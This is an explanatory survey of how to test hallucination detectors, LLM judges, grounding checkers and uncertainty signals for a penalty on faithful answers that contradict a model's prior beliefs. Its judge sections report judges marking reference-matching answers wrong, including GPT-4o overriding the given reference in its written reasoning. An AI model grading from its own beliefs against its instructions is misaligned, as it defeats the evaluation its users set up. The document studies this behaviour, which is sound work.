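Some uses tolerate very few false alarms, and a detector with high overall accuracy can miss most hallucinations under that limit. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before deciding whether an answer is a hallucination. At its default threshold, the model was 83% accurate overall, catching 82.9% of hallucinations and flagging 17.3% of sound answers. When they raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of sound answers, it caught 35.4% of hallucinations.

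Reasoning before giving a verdict generally made detectors more accurate overall, but it also pushed their scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts became about as confident as right ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detectors therefore usually caught more hallucinations when they didn't reason first. One exception was the model QwQ-32B on questions about Covid, where it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the scores from the two methods raised the share caught to 79.2%.

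A test of conflict should therefore include a threshold with few false alarms, which requires many facts. With 200 facts, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only two false alarms, so one badly written passage could shift the threshold. With 2,000 facts, it allows 20. The tester should also report how many mismatching answers the detector catches at each threshold, because a low penalty may just mean that the detector rarely flags anything.

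The prompt can affect the penalty as much as the threshold does. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but barely changed how the models ranked. Testers can therefore compare penalties across LLM judges only if they give every judge the same instructions.

### Why one ranking score can hide the penalty

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer. Calculating one AUROC over all four cells can hide the conflict penalty completely. Suppose a detector gives every answer in a cell the same score:

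| | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answer | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mismatching answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every mismatching answer scores higher than every matching one, so the AUROC is 1. But a tester who had seen only the original passages would probably set the threshold at 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. The detector would then flag every faithful answer after an altered passage, a conflict penalty of 100 points. A threshold of 0.45 would separate all the answers correctly, but the tester would have no reason to choose it from the original passages alone.

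Overall accuracy can also hide a conflict penalty when few of the facts in a benchmark have altered passages. If only a tenth did, the detector with 95% accuracy on unaltered passages and 67.5% on altered ones would score 92.25% overall. It would narrowly beat a detector that was right 92% of the time in every cell and so had no conflict penalty.

AUROC is sensitive to the mix for a further reason. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the score for a pooled dataset into two parts:

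pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of comparisons between two answers from the same group. The other comparisons partly reflect whether the detector scores one whole group higher than another. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) likens the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

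*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs an extreme case with three groups of answers. One score ranks the answers perfectly within each group, but its values depend mostly on the group, so its AUROC is 1 in each group and 0.67 on an equal mixture. A second score, with an AUROC of 0.71 in every group, does better on that mixture. The paper also compares 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 saved answers from one language model. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

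Reporting separate AUROCs for original and altered passages solves the problem of the mix, but not the problem of the threshold. In the example with four scores, both AUROCs are 1. A more useful measure is the probability that a matching answer after an altered passage scores higher than a matching answer after an original one. A detector with no penalty would get 0.5, and the detector in the example gets 1.

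### Is the penalty rational?

A conflict penalty isn't necessarily a fault, because most claims that contradict settled belief are false and deserve more suspicion. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a 2024 case in which a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice was faithful to its source, a joke on a forum. A detector that only checked whether the source supported the advice would have passed it, while one with a conflict penalty might have flagged it.

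Suppose only 50 of 1,000 claims that contradict settled belief are true, and a detector flags 30% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. It leaves 35 true claims and 190 false ones unflagged, so only about 16% of the unflagged claims are true. It flags 15 true claims and 760 false ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. A conflict test would count the 15 false alarms against the detector, but the 190 false claims it missed would cause more trouble for someone relying on it.

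If half of the 1,000 claims were true, as in a balanced test, the same detector would pass 350 true claims and 100 false ones. About 78% of the claims it passed would then be true. The odds show why the figure changes so much:

odds that a passed claim is true = odds before the check × (0.70 ÷ 0.20)

In both cases, a pass from the detector multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3.5. If the odds start at 1 to 19, a passed claim has a 16% chance of being true, and if they start at 1 to 1, it has a 78% chance. With one true claim in 20, the detector would have to multiply the odds by 19 to make a passed claim as likely to be true as false. If it still flagged 30% of the true claims, it would need to flag about 96% of the false ones.

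A mathematical result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) makes the objection more precise. The paper studies scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It shows that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. Similarly, if surprising claims are unfaithful more often than ordinary ones, a detector whose flags are equally reliable for both will have more false alarms or more misses on surprising claims. Some conflict penalty could therefore be unavoidable in a detector with equally reliable flags.

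This objection applies to truth checks, but not to support checks. Whether a biography supports "English" doesn't depend on how often surprising biographies are right. Even in a truth check, a low base rate justifies only initial suspicion, which strong enough evidence should overcome.

*Don't Pick a Winner* describes how to combine the two. When a passage and a model's memory disagree, and one of them is right:

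log odds that the passage is right = log prior odds + log strength of the evidence

The prior here is how often passages from this kind of source turn out to be right when they conflict with the model's memory. A reader would presumably give a peer-reviewed journal a higher prior than a joke forum. The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the evidence would be if the passage were right than if the memory were right.

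A fixed rule about which source to trust can't adapt to different priors. *Don't Pick a Winner* tests this by giving models the same questions with right and wrong contexts, and scoring them by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when the context was wrong. Methods that relied more on memory scored higher with wrong contexts but lower with right ones.

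A detector score that rises with how far the context shifts a model's predictions can indicate a conflict between the context and the model, but not which of them to trust. In a Llama model given wrong contexts, one measure of this shift averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

One solution is to keep the prior separate from the detector's assessment of the evidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* gives a formula for adjusting a probability *P* when the share of right passages changes from π₀ to π:

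logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. In the example with 1,000 claims, a passed claim has a 78% chance of being true when half of the claims are true. If only 5% are true, the chance falls to 16%, the same figure as before. A user can make this adjustment only if the detector hasn't already lowered its score because the claim is surprising, since otherwise the surprise would be counted twice.

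In a test with injected facts, the tester stipulates that the passage is right, which sets the prior on the source to 1. A judge that has been told this and still flags "English" makes an error in that test, even if the same flag would be sensible for a forum post.

### What carries over to real claims

These adjustments assume that the rate at which the detector flags true claims, and the rate at which it flags false ones, are the same in the test as in real use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checked this assumption with a program that looks for economic announcements in share-index futures prices. On two sets of dates, where 82% and 100% were real announcement dates, an average of 95.5% of the program's detections were correct. On a third set, where about 10% were real, 18.3% were correct.

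A formula based on the third set's own base rate and detection rate predicted 17.7%, very close to the actual figure. But even the detection rate varied between sets, with the program finding 90% of the real announcements in one and about two-thirds in the other two. A tester should therefore expect error rates to carry over better than the reliability of a flag, but shouldn't assume they stay constant.

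The ranking of detectors may be more stable. If only 2% of references were invented, only about 16% of flags would be correct even for the independent tool with the most reliable flags in Kim and colleagues' tests. But varying the share of invented references from 1% to 5% hardly changed the ranking, because it depends on the ratio of each tool's detection rate to its false-alarm rate.

| Result from an injected set | Does it carry over to real surprising claims? |
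|---|---|
| Flag rate on faithful answers | Roughly, if the real evidence is as clear as the altered passages |
| Conflict penalty | Under the same condition; the order of detectors probably carries over better than the size |
| Share of flags that are correct | No; recalculate it from the real base rate |
| Share of passed claims that are true | No; recalculate it from the real base rate |
| Accuracy or AUROC over all cells | No; it depends on the mix of cells |

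Probabilities are harder to transfer. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes a system trained on facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and tested on ordinary documents. It gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. Changing the prior moved the probabilities in the right direction, but they were still wrong.

A tester also can't use an injected set to estimate the flag rate on false claims, which the base-rate calculation puts at 80%, because none of the four cells contains a surprising claim with bad evidence. "English" after the original biography has no support at all, while false claims in the real world often come with an argument or some data. To estimate this rate, the tester has to add passages that give bad arguments for the injected fact, such as one concluding that Darrieux's mother tongue was English because she made films in Hollywood.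 A detector that passes "English" after both this passage and the clear biography has no conflict penalty, but it can't tell good evidence from bad.

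## Testing language-model judges and grounding checkers

LLM judges and grounding checkers are language models that have learned facts about the world, and these facts can affect their verdicts even when the task doesn't require them. For example, if a biography of Danielle Darrieux says that her mother tongue was English, no other information about her is needed to confirm that "Her mother tongue was English" agrees with it. Researchers have measured the effect of learned facts on judges in some detail, but there is much less evidence for grounding checkers.

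### Where a prior can enter

A common prompt for judges is the template that OpenAI published with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It gives the judge a question, a "gold target" and a predicted answer, explains the grades with worked examples, and tells the judge to reply with one letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the important information in the gold target and contradicts none of it. The template does not require the judge to check whether the gold target is true, so comparing the two short texts would be enough. But the judge generates the letter as it generates any other text, so anything it has learned about the question can influence the grade. If it learned that Darrieux's mother tongue was French, it may mark "English" as incorrect even when the gold target is "English".

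A trained grounding checker has the narrower job of taking a document and a claim and returning the probability that the document supports the claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document, and hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it or can't be verified from it. This definition depends only on the document, but a checker's verdict can also depend on facts learned in earlier training, because developers usually make such a checker by further training a general language model. One version of MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and FaithLens has 8 billion, which is enough to store a great many facts.

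*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) shows how a prior can affect this kind of task. In one experiment, language models judged whether one sentence followed from another. The experimenters replaced the first sentence with a random one, so the right answer was always no. The models still answered yes more often when they recognised the second sentence as attested. A checker with this bias would pass "French" after the altered biography, which is a miss. The conflict penalty concerns the opposite error, flagging "English", and a checker could easily have one fault without the other.

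### Thirteen judges and a swapped reference

Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough test of judges so far, replacing reference answers with wrong ones. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about more and less famous subjects) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded the same prewritten answers against both the original and the swapped references. The researchers inspected the swaps and the answers by hand.

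Their main measure is an accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Each accuracy is an average over equal numbers of answers that match the reference and answers that don't, so a judge that always gave the same grade would score 50%.

The gaps were largest on SciQ. The last two columns of the table give the share of matching answers that each judge accepted when the reference was swapped. With original references, every judge accepted at least 96%. "Think" marks model versions that write out their reasoning before answering.

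| Judge | Accuracy, random swaps (original → swapped) | Accuracy, plausible swaps (original → swapped) | Faithful answers accepted, random | Faithful answers accepted, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 14.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 | 32.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 → 44.2 | 73.2 → 64.0 | 40.4 | 98.9 |
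| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6 → 56.5 | 96.7 → 85.4 | 25.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 30.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 → 57.2 | 93.7 → 78.6 | 18.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 → 45.7 | 91.0 → 74.5 | 23.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 | 47.1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 → 54.7 | 93.6 → 77.2 | 18.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 14.7 | 81.8 |
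| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 → 58.3 | 97.3 → 86.9 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 |

GPT-4o's conflict penalty on these questions is more than 80 percentage points with random swaps and almost 39 with plausible ones. GPT-5's is about one point or less in both cases.

Lee and colleagues report that judges did worst on the faithful answer, which matches the swapped reference and is therefore correct. With random swaps, this is true of nine judges. The exceptions are GPT-5, the two "think" models and, on most question sets, Qwen-2.5-72B. With plausible swaps, it clearly holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and most of the other judges accepted the memory answer more often than they rejected the faithful one.

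Judges with similar accuracy could fail in different ways. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference and 14.5% of the memory answers, which didn't match, so the reference made almost no difference. It seems to have rejected the matching answers because they were false and the memory answers because they didn't match. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 30% of the matching answers and 58% of the memory answers, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often graded from memory. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 93% of the matching answers but also 76% of the memory answers. Its conflict penalty is small mainly because it accepted most answers of both kinds.

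The pattern was similar but milder on the other question sets. GPT-4o's gap with random swaps was 37 points on NQ-Open, 33 on FreshQA and 27 on PopQA, while GPT-5's never exceeded 3. With plausible swaps, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a gap above 6 points on any set other than SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA was easier because most of its questions ask "who", so a substituted name still makes sense.

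Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30 points and Qwen-2.5-7B one of 24.

### Is the prior really the cause?

Lee and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the control that used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. In that control, the gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared.

This control is a little weaker than it looks. The judge's own answer is usually plausible, so the fair comparison is with plausible swaps, where most judges already had only a small gap on NQ-Open. In this set, the original reference also contradicts the judge. If belief decided the verdicts, accuracy should have been higher with the swapped references than with the originals. The two were about equal, probably because a judge often disagrees with an answer key where it has no firm belief or where both answers are acceptable. In one example, the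 two references are "separationism" and "secularism".

Two other results also suggest that the gap comes from the judges' priors. All the judges had larger gaps when the substitute was famous. A judge probably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none about Jeong Ji-u, the substitute in another question. On FreshQA, the gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, on which judges presumably have weaker priors. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a judge to screen surprising research, because the most surprising research overturns long-settled facts. However, FreshQA is small and its questions were divided into three groups, so the size of the difference between fact types is uncertain.

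One objection is that the random swaps are absurd. For example, one makes Bing Russell, an actor, the main enemy of Mowgli in *The Jungle Book*. Nobody would write such a reference in practice, and it may be reasonable for a judge to reject it. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's task is to grade against the reference, even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge, and that they needed artificial swaps to create a controlled conflict.

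The reply is right about the judge's task. When the answer and the reference both name Bing Russell, a judge that marks the answer incorrect has failed to follow a simple rule. But that doesn't make the random-swap figures a good guide to how judges treat surprising but sensible claims. The plausible swaps are a better guide, and they suggest a smaller problem, concentrated in certain models. These swaps still conflict with what the judges believe, since all thirteen considered the substitutes wrong.

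A smaller flaw is that the instructions asked for a paragraph of two to five sentences for the original answer but a single sentence for the swapped one, so the two kinds of matching answer may differ in length as well as in truth. This can hardly explain why the penalty was 80 points for one judge and one point for another that graded the same answers.

### Prompting and reasoning

The SimpleQA template doesn't mention that the reference might be false, so an unclear instruction could explain some of these failures. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in four ways. First, they added to the prompt that the reference might differ from the judge's own knowledge and that only the reference counted. Second, they included worked examples with swapped references. Third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the grade. Fourth, they took a majority vote over several such step-by-step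 attempts. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points, first for random and then for plausible swaps.

| Question set | Standard template | Explicit instruction | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
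| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

The explicit instruction removed 30% to 40% of the gap with random swaps but at most 14% with plausible ones. So unclear instructions probably explain part of the effect in the main experiment, but not most of it. The worked examples made the results with plausible swaps slightly worse on every question set, even though one example used the same question about the best goalkeeper, with its swapped answers.

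Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on all four sets with plausible swaps and increased it on three of the four sets with random swaps. To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases with random swaps that GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference in its written reasoning. In the *Jungle Book* case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, noted that the candidate repeated the incorrect name, and gave Shere Khan as the right answer. The researchers picked only failures, so these cases show how reasoning goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

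Models trained to reason did much better than a model that was only asked to reason. Qwen-3-30B-think scored 85.2% on SciQ with random swaps, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary Qwen-3-30B. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

It isn't settled whether stronger models will have this problem. Sun, Bai and Dredze, who tested models on plausible and implausible contradictions, also compared GPT-4o's grades with people's on 50 answers. Agreement averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between two people on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One passage said that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper, motor oil and other things, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated the passage, on the grounds that the advice was dangerous.

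Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that newer models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 had many firm beliefs and had trouble ignoring a conflicting passage. But they tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions. Lee and colleagues tested its predecessor, GPT-5, as a judge and found almost no gap. Their result should count for more because it measures judging directly, though it covers only short answers and a single model. Sun, Bai and Dredze also avoided the problem for most of their questions by making them multiple-choice, so the answers can be graded without a judge.

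### Passing what the judge already believes

A judge's prior beliefs can also make it too lenient. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this by taking correct summaries of news articles and inserting short descriptions that the articles didn't contain. Some descriptions were true, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and others false, such as "a city in America". Judges had to classify each of 1,336 summaries as having a true addition, a false addition or none, and the three groups were similar in size.

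The judges did badly. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. True additions were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made when reasoning step by step. In 19, it missed the hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added detail came from the article. Retrieving evidence from the article, and then from a knowledge base if something was missing, corrected 11 of the 19 and raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 0.50.

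The strict standard accounts for some of this, since many readers would accept a summary that explains where Belfast is. Qi and colleagues also assumed that the articles were correct, so no summary could be both faithful and false, and their data contain nothing like "English" after the altered biography. The study shows that judges pass unsupported statements they believe, but it can't show whether they flag supported statements they disbelieve.

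In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same leniency by removing evidence. They asked a model whether a document supported or refuted a claim (for example, that Queen is a British rock band formed in London) and which sentences showed it. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the document should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The models often kept their verdicts, sometimes citing irrelevant sentences.

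The same method works as an extra control in a test with injected facts. If a judge accepts "French" when the biography it was given says nothing about Darrieux's language, it is relying on its prior knowledge instead of the text. This control needs no altered facts, but it can only detect leniency towards claims the judge believes.

Fact-checking studies can also count it as a success when a model rejects the evidence it is given. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven models for verdicts on claims, mostly from fact-checking websites. They called a model confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. If that verdict was right, they then showed the model evidence altered to contradict it. Confident models kept the right verdict in between 30% (Llama3-8B)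 and 72% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases. The researchers count this as a success because they want verdicts that are true of the world. A support check rewards following the evidence provided, so it would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 worst of the seven and Llama3-8B best.

The other half of the experiment is closer to a real discovery, because the model's verdict was wrong and the evidence was genuine. When models were confidently wrong, none switched to the right verdict in more than 44% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in only 25%. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors and 67% of its uncertain ones. Some of the failures may have occurred because the evidence didn't quite settle the claim, a common problem in political fact-checking that altered passages are written to avoid. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Still, the results suggest that invented facts aren't the only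 reason models resist evidence.

### When the judge's bias looks like the model's fault

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to check whether another model follows its evidence. If the judge marks down faithful answers that contradict its own beliefs, the other model will look unfaithful. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this.

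Nine open models received small sets of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, and had to express them in one or more natural sentences. The facts came from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. They had a factual version, a counterfactual version with names and dates swapped for others of the same type, and a fictional version with invented entities. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge then rated how faithful each text was to its input, from 1 to 5.

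With Kimi K3 as the judge, the average score was 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The penalty for counterfactual inputs was 0.049 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the penalty on the same texts was 0.177, more than three times as large. A researcher using only DeepSeek would have concluded that the nine models have a definite problem with inputs they don't believe.

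The researchers chose between the judges partly by how well each agreed with human ratings. They rated 540 texts themselves and used the ratings to tune the judge's prompt, then rated another 108 texts as a check. Kimi's agreement with the human ratings, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 in both samples. DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 to 0.35, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 agreed best, at 0.78 and 0.76, but was too expensive to use on the full set of more than 100,000 texts.

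Even Kimi's scores favored factual inputs. They were higher than the human raters' scores by 0.35 points on factual inputs and by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is several times the penalty of 0.049, so the judge's bias might explain the whole penalty. We can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the sample that humans rated deliberately included many bad texts. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and that they can't cleanly separate it from the judge's bias.

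Overall agreement would not have exposed the problem, because it doesn't show whether a judge's errors differ between factual and counterfactual inputs. DeepSeek seemed acceptable by that measure, coming within one point of the human rating on 81% of the first sample. Prewritten answers make the difference simple to check, since the tester already knows which answers are faithful and can measure the judge's conflict penalty before using the judge for grading.

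Telling the judge the type of input didn't help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 on average, mostly on counterfactual inputs, and its agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi's scores changed by about as much as they did between two runs of the same prompt.

The penalties are far smaller than those Lee and colleagues measured, and the choice of facts probably explains much of the difference. Kochelka and colleagues picked obscure local facts, so a judge has few beliefs for the altered versions to contradict. When they asked the judges which texts were factual, DeepSeek called 45% of the counterfactual ones factual, and Kimi called 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. Neither judge was harsher than people were on texts it took to be counterfactual. DeepSeek's larger penalty therefore probably doesn't come simply from rejecting what it disbelieves, and its cause remains unclear.

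Some of the models' errors were real. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. A judge is right to penalize this answer for contradicting the input. Only a comparison with known labels can distinguish such correct penalties from those caused by the judge's bias.

A small pilot suggests that the choice of judge can also affect results when reference material is incomplete rather than contradictory. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B questions that their reference material only partly covered. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's share of question parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, there was no detectable difference between the two models. The test has only 30 cases, and Mohammadi calls the result fragile.

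### Trained grounding checkers

There seems to be no published test of a trained grounding checker on altered passages, including MiniCheck, FaithLens, and two widely used checkers from companies, HHEM (Vectara) and Lynx (Patronus AI). We can therefore only make an informed guess about their conflict penalties.

Good results on standard benchmarks don't show whether a checker relies on the document or on its prior beliefs. Si and colleagues report that FaithLens beats much larger models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, on average over 12 tasks such as checking summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. These tasks weren't designed to contradict a checker's prior beliefs, so a checker could do well while relying on them, because they will mostly agree with the document.

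A small checker may do better than a large judge because it knows fewer facts and is trained to compare claims with documents. But FaithLens appears to start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Lee and colleagues' judge of the same name and size accepted only 40% of faithful answers on SciQ when the swaps were random. With plausible swaps it accepted 99% of faithful answers, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong answers when the reference was the original. Further training would have to correct both the rejection of faithful answers and the acceptance of wrong ones.

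Ordinary training may not teach a checker to follow the document. Deng and colleagues point out that a model trained only on claims with their evidence in place is not penalised for reaching the right verdict from memory. How developers filter their data could also matter. Si and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, label each training example, and they discarded examples where its label differed from the existing one. This is a reasonable way to remove noise. But if the data included altered passages and the large model sometimes relied on its prior beliefs when labelling them, the filter would discard examples that could teach a checker to follow the document.

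Training on contrasting evidence is the most promising remedy. Deng and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without it, and the correct output for the version without evidence was "not enough information". These models relied more on the evidence than models with standard training. VitaminC, an older dataset, goes further by pairing each claim with two similar passages, one that supports it and one that refutes it. Most of the passages come from real Wikipedia edits. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reports that training on these pairs made classifiers more sensitive to small changes in the evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on cases where the reference contradicts what they have already learned, but they didn't test this.

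VitaminC could also serve as a first test. It has 488,904 pairs of claims and evidence, a third of them with revisions that annotators wrote. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses the real edits in VitaminC's test set to extract 5,227 cases in which the right verdict on a claim flips only because a number in the evidence changed. A checker that gives the same verdict for both versions of the evidence has missed the change. But few models will have a firm belief about most of these numbers, and a checker may have been trained on this public data. To measure a conflict penalty, a tester would still have to ask the checker's underlying model what it believes and write altered passages that contradict those beliefs. This experiment would be inexpensive with a few hundred facts and a model of 8 billion parameters.

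## Testing signals based on the model's uncertainty

An uncertainty signal, unlike a judge or a grounding checker, depends on what the answering model believes. It flags an answer when that model seems unsure, so it is likely to wrongly flag a faithful answer mainly when the altered passage leaves the model unsure.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The cheapest signal is the probability of the answer's words. Because longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, researchers often use perplexity, which corrects for length. In the form that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, apply to answers based on retrieved passages, it is:

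perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σₜ ln P(token t | question, passages, earlier tokens) ]

Here N is the number of tokens. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. The detector flags answers with a high perplexity.

Other signals use agreement between repeated samples. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), SelfCheckGPT has the model write a main answer without randomness and then several more with random sampling. It compares each sentence of the main answer with the samples, for instance by estimating how likely the samples are to contradict it.

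Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how far the samples differ in meaning. "English" and "Her first language was English" count as the same answer because each implies the other. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, give a version that needs only counts:

semantic entropy = −Σⱼ (cⱼ/N) ln(cⱼ/N)

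Here N is the number of samples and cⱼ is the number in meaning group j. If seven of ten samples about Danielle Darrieux mean "English" and three mean "French", the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and about 0.69 if they split evenly between the two.

Perplexity and SelfCheckGPT score a particular answer, but semantic entropy scores the whole set of samples. If seven samples answer "English" and three answer "French", both answers get a score of 0.61, so semantic entropy can't distinguish the faithful answer from the memory answer.

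Token probabilities and samples can also disagree. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model chose option D with near certainty, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that certain of D would rarely produce other answers under the same settings, so the sampling settings presumably differed. Testers should report their sampling settings, because these can determine whether an answer looks safe.

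### What each signal should do with an injected fact

Suppose that a model, given no passage, assigns a probability of 0.95 to "French" and 0.05 to "English". The table shows how the signals would behave in four cases.

| Case | Probability of "English" | Likely samples | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage wins | 0.99 | Ten "English" | "English": 1.01 | 0 |
| Passage and memory compete | 0.70 | Seven "English", three "French" | "English": 1.43 | 0.61 |
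| Memory wins | 0.01 | Ten "French" | "French": 1.01 | 0 |
| The tester leaves the passage out | 0.05 | Nine or ten "French" | "English": 20 | 0 to 0.33 |

If the model follows the passage, "English" passes every check, with no penalty for contradicting the model's memory. If it follows the passage in some samples and its memory in others, the samples disagree and the detector is likely to flag the faithful answer. If it follows its memory throughout, it repeats "French" with full confidence, and perplexity, sampling agreement and semantic entropy all fail to flag that answer.

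Without the passage, perplexity measures the model's prior, so it flags nearly every faithful answer. SelfCheckGPT would also flag these answers if its samples were generated from the question alone, because nearly all of the samples would contradict "English". Semantic entropy would pass "English", but only because the model assigns high probability to a different answer.

Even slight competition can produce a large conflict penalty. Suppose that after an original biography, each sample has a 0.5% chance of giving an answer other than "French". If the model is sampled ten times per question, about 5% of questions will have at least one sample that differs from the rest, so a tester who accepts 5% false alarms can flag every such split. If each sample has a 5% chance of answering "French" after the altered biography, about 40% of questions will have a split. The conflict penalty would then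 be 35 percentage points, even though the model follows the passage 95% of the time.

The penalty should also be largest when the model's prior is moderately strong. The passage overrides a weak prior, while a very strong one makes the model answer from memory, leaving no faithful answer to flag.

How often the passage and the model's memory compete depends on the model and the prompt. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the model's prior was right and the passage was wrong, Claude Opus gave the passage's answer 31% of the time and its own 59%, while GPT-3.5 gave the passage's answer 63% of the time and its own 24%. These figures count answers across many questions, so a model could still have been certain of each answer. Jeripity Venkata found that more recent models follow a contradicting sentence almost every time if it simply precedes the question, so the passage should usually determine their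 answers.

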